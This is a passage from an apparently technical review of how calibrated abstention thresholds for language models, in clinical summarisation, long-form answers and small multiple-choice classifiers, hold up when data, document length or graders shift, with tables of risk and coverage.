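| Doctor–patient dialogues | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.4 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Hospital stays | 7.9 | 10.3 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| Chest X-ray reports | 10.4 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 5.7 | 11.1 |
| Discharge notes | 9.5 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| Biomedical articles | 8.3 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

Average risk stayed at or below 15% in 19 of the 20 transfers. It was 15.5% in the other, which applied thresholds from discharge notes to records of hospital stays.

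Bedi and colleagues attribute this to the distance between the original risk and the target, and the table supports their explanation. Thresholds from X-ray reports had a risk of 2.1% on their own data and 11.1% on biomedical articles. They met the target despite this fivefold increase only because they had started 12.9 points below the limit. Thresholds from discharge notes started 5.9 points below it, and their risk rose by 6.4 points on hospital stays, so they missed the target. Risk rose in nine of the 20 transfers, and all nine would have missed the target if every pair of thresholds had started at exactly 15% and its risk had changed by as many points as it did.

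Four of the successes were also nearly guaranteed. X-ray reports average eight sentences, and under a tenth of the sentences are omissions, so many reports contain no omissions and have a loss of zero whatever the thresholds.

The margin gives clinicians more to read. Even on the data used to set them, the thresholds marked 62% of the sentences in records of hospital stays, 66% of those in discharge notes and 72% of those in articles. A system that marks two-thirds of a document will rarely miss much, whatever the document is about. The published risks are also averages over splits, so some individual pairs of thresholds may have failed to meet the target in transfers that count as successes.

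### Longer documents and different graders

A second part of the same system flags sentences in the summary that the record does not support. Its risk is the share of documents with at least one unsupported sentence left unflagged. Bedi and colleagues calibrated its threshold to meet the 15% target only on average over calibration sets. For discharge notes, the risk on a random test split was 12.7%, a smaller margin below the target than the first part had. The risk was 17.5% when they chose the threshold on short notes and applied it to long ones, and 8.5% when they did the reverse.

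This can happen even if the flags are as reliable as before. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of being an unflagged error, a 20-sentence summary has an 18% chance of containing at least one such error, and a 40-sentence summary has a 33% chance. A shift in document length alone can therefore invalidate a threshold meant to limit errors per document.

A threshold can also fail when the grading changes. Bedi and colleagues used GPT-5's labels for calibration, then had two clinicians independently label 46 of the documents and recalculated the risk at the same thresholds. Only the labels differed between calculations. For records of hospital stays, the risk of missed omissions was 7.6% by GPT-5's labels and 9.9% and 9.7% by the clinicians'. For dialogues, it was 3.3% by GPT-5's labels, 6.7% by one clinician's and 21.0% by the other's. These estimates rest on 15 or 16 documents of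 each kind, most of them from the calibration data, so the 21.0% is imprecise, but it does show that a change of grader can use up a margin of nearly 12 points.

In a related test, Bedi and colleagues added errors to the calibration labels for unsupported sentences. Random errors did limited harm. On dialogues, the risk stayed within the target even when the labels missed up to a fifth of the unsupported sentences. The risk rose most when the labeller and the scoring model made the same mistakes, reaching 27% for discharge notes. Both models in the main experiment come from OpenAI's GPT-5 family, so they could plausibly share mistakes.

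Unvalidated thresholds did worse than validated ones. Programs for detecting unsupported text often come with a default threshold of 0.5. With that default, the risk exceeded 15% in five of seven combinations of detector and dataset, ranging from 15.8% to 19.6%. In one other combination, the detector met the target by flagging 58% of all summary sentences.

### Long answers and a threshold without a margin

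Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, studied a system that makes doubtful claims vaguer instead of withholding the whole answer. For example, if a model has low confidence in Amelia Earhart's exact date of birth, it can give only the year. The model splits its answer into single claims, states a confidence in each, and writes progressively vaguer versions of any claim whose confidence is below the threshold. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above the threshold, and deletes the claim if no version qualifies.

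For each labelled claim, Goren and colleagues find the lowest threshold at which the version the system keeps is correct. They sort these values and choose as the threshold the one that is high enough for a share 1 − *α* of the claims. With 999 claims and a target *α* of 10%, this is the 900th-lowest value. Some claims have no correct version, so deleting a claim has to count as correct. The rule therefore limits the share of all original claims that end up wrong, which corresponds to the answered-and-wrong rate.

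Goren and colleagues' rule guarantees that the risk will probably be within some distance *ε* of the target *α*, above or below it. Bedi and colleagues' omission thresholds had to pass a test that leaves risk well below the limit. Goren and colleagues' threshold has no such margin, so transferring it to new data is a harder test of whether the scores themselves are stable.

They chose thresholds on 76 questions from LongFact, which covers 38 subjects, and applied them to FactScore, a set of 183 requests for biographies. They report that the risk on the biographies stayed broadly in line with the targets, most closely at the lower targets, but that the trade-off between risk and retained information was worse than on LongFact.

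This is encouraging, but the published result is a plot of the average over five models, which can hide failures by individual models. The four open models did much worse on biographies than on LongFact, as measured by the area under the risk–coverage curve (from 0 to 100, lower is better). For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the area was 59.0 on biographies and 27.9 on LongFact. For GPT-5.2 it was 7.5 and 12.5, so the shift took this model to easier data. The comparison is rough because the areas may cover different ranges of retained information. If GPT-5.2's risk fell while some of the others' rose, the average could look fine even though several thresholds had missed their targets. The average also doesn't show how well the threshold worked for GPT-5.2, the newest answering model in these four experiments.

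The calibration data are also limited. Each of the 100 repetitions used 30% of the prompts, or about 23 answers from LongFact. At roughly 61 claims per answer, this gives about 1,400 claims, which the theorem assumes are interchangeable with any new claim. But claims from the same answer are not independent, so they carry much less information than the same number of claims from separate answers.

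### Nine shifts for small models that choose from a list

The widest of the four tests also had the clearest failures. Saeed and colleagues trained two open language models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B (0.6 and 4 billion parameters), to choose from a supplied list of options. Their score comes from a small model that predicts mistakes from the answer probabilities and the number of options. They validated a single threshold on four familiar tasks and two further datasets, with a target risk of 10% and *δ* = 0.10, and then applied it to nine kinds of new data.

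In this part of the study, streams of questions switched from familiar to new data. The table shows coverage and selective risk after the switch, averaged over 50 simulated streams, for the first of three training runs of each model.

| New data | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Bank customers' messages, 77 options | No answers | No answers |
| Financial tweets, 20 options | No answers | No answers |
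| MMLU exam questions | 18%, 27.3% wrong | 67%, 16.0% wrong |
| News topics, class frequencies up to 10:1 | 87%, 5.4% wrong | 93%, 6.1% wrong |
| News topics, class frequencies up to 100:1 | 89%, 7.1% wrong | 94%, 8.6% wrong |
| Requests, half of them fitting no listed purpose | 14%, 7.2% wrong | No answers |
| Options in a different order | 61%, 9.7% wrong | 91%, 5.6% wrong |
| Options reworded | 63%, 10.3% wrong | 91%, 7.2% wrong |
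| A near-duplicate option added | 53%, 6.5% wrong | 80%, 3.8% wrong |

Accuracy fell most on the bank customers' messages, where Qwen3-0.6B sorted only 19% correctly, but the threshold still worked because the model's scores were so low that the system declined them all. MMLU did more harm, although accuracy fell less. The smaller model scored 47% and the larger 71%, compared with 79% and 91% on familiar tasks. Saeed and colleagues describe these as questions that resemble the familiar ones but that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Answers with the same score were therefore wrong more often than on familiar tasks.

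Declining every question in a dataset can also make the average risk look lower. For Qwen3-0.6B, the average over all nine datasets is 8.2% if the two where the system answered nothing count as zero, as they do in the paper's averages. Over the seven datasets where it did answer, the average is 10.5%.

The three training runs gave 27 tests per model, but the runs are not independent because they share test questions. With the learned score, risk exceeded the 10% target in five tests of Qwen3-0.6B and three of Qwen3-4B. Saeed and colleagues also tried the model's highest answer probability as the score, validated in the same way. Risk then exceeded the target in 15 tests of the smaller model and five of the larger one, and the smaller model's average risk was 16.0%, compared with 6.4% with the learned score.

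The two scores rank answers almost equally well. For Qwen3-0.6B, the area under the risk–coverage curve averaged 0.229 with the highest probability and 0.228 with the learned score. Better ranking within each dataset therefore does not explain the difference in violations. Saeed and colleagues suggest that one cut-off on the highest probability does not carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options, whereas the learned score takes that number into account. Raw probabilities had a similar weakness in Kamath and colleagues' mixed test.

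With the learned score, Qwen3-4B answered 55.8% of the new questions at a 10% target and 50.5% at a 5% target. It exceeded the 10% target in three tests and the 5% target in seven. Here too, part of the success at 10% therefore came from a limit that was loose for these data.

Other 5% thresholds produced no violations because they allowed almost no answers. When Saeed and colleagues validated on familiar tasks alone, the smaller model answered none of the new questions and the larger one answered 1.4%. In four of the six training runs, no candidate threshold had a low enough error rate to pass. In another, the strictest candidate failed, which ended the fixed sequence before it reached later candidates that would have passed. Saeed and colleagues call the resulting absence of violations vacuous.

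When the correct option was missing from the list, Qwen3-0.6B declined only 36% of the questions and Qwen3-4B only 17%, using the learned score and the 10% threshold. Any answer to these questions was wrong, so the more accurate model, Qwen3-4B, gave more wrong answers. Adding more signals to the score did not reliably fix this. With the expanded score and a threshold from familiar tasks, Qwen3-4B declined 72%, 14% and 38% of the questions in its three training runs.

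Saeed and colleagues also let the system switch to a more conservative threshold when a monitor detected a shift. On MMLU, this cut the share of streams with a risk above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. On the requests that often fitted no listed purpose, the smaller model's share rose from 20% to 38%. Its coverage there had dropped to about 5% of a 200-question stream, or nine answers. One mistake in nine answers gives an observed risk of 11%, so many of these violations may be due to the small number of answers rather than a worse threshold.

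### When no new threshold restores the old trade-off

Moving the threshold corrects for a shift that raises or lowers every confidence score equally, but not for one that makes the scores rank predictions less accurately. Rabanser and Papernot found this worse ranking on corrupted images.

The video experiment may show the same problem. When the number of frames fell from 18 to six, coverage fell by ten percentage points. The model had fewer right answers with six frames, so at the observed risk of about 9%, even a perfect ranking could have released only 78% of the answers, compared with 83% with 18 frames. This accounts for five of the ten points. The threshold also withheld a larger share of the right answers, 31% with six frames compared with 23% with 18. The evidence is weak because a few tied scores could produce a difference of this size.

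On the bank customers' messages and the financial tweets, Saeed and colleagues found that 30–60% of answers were wrong even among the 5% in which Qwen3-0.6B was most confident. A threshold that released only those answers would have an error rate three to six times the 10% target. With those scores, a threshold could do no better than withhold every answer, as the system did.

Results after retraining help to separate the two kinds of damage. The researchers retrained the models on labelled examples from the new data, kept the updates that clearly helped, and set a new threshold for each dataset on 160 further examples. On the requests that often fitted no listed purpose, the threshold from familiar tasks still released no answers from the retrained Qwen3-0.6B. The new threshold released 44.5% of its answers, of which 4.5% were wrong. For Qwen3-4B, the new threshold released 67.0%, of which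 3.5% were wrong. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, but the old threshold was in the wrong place.

For the bank customers' messages, the new threshold still released no answers, although retraining had raised accuracy to 56% for the smaller model and 68% for the larger. With a perfect ranking, models that accurate could have answered 62% and 76% of the messages at a 10% target. The small sample may be part of the reason, since a threshold needs at least 22 error-free answers to pass at this target and *δ*, and there were only 160 examples. On the financial tweets, the new thresholds released only five answers from the smaller model, two of them wrong, and 22 from the larger, six of them wrong.

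Making the task easier helped far more than moving the threshold. Before this retraining, Qwen3-0.6B correctly sorted 18.6% of the bank customers' messages when choosing among all 77 purposes, and 81.2% when choosing among only five.
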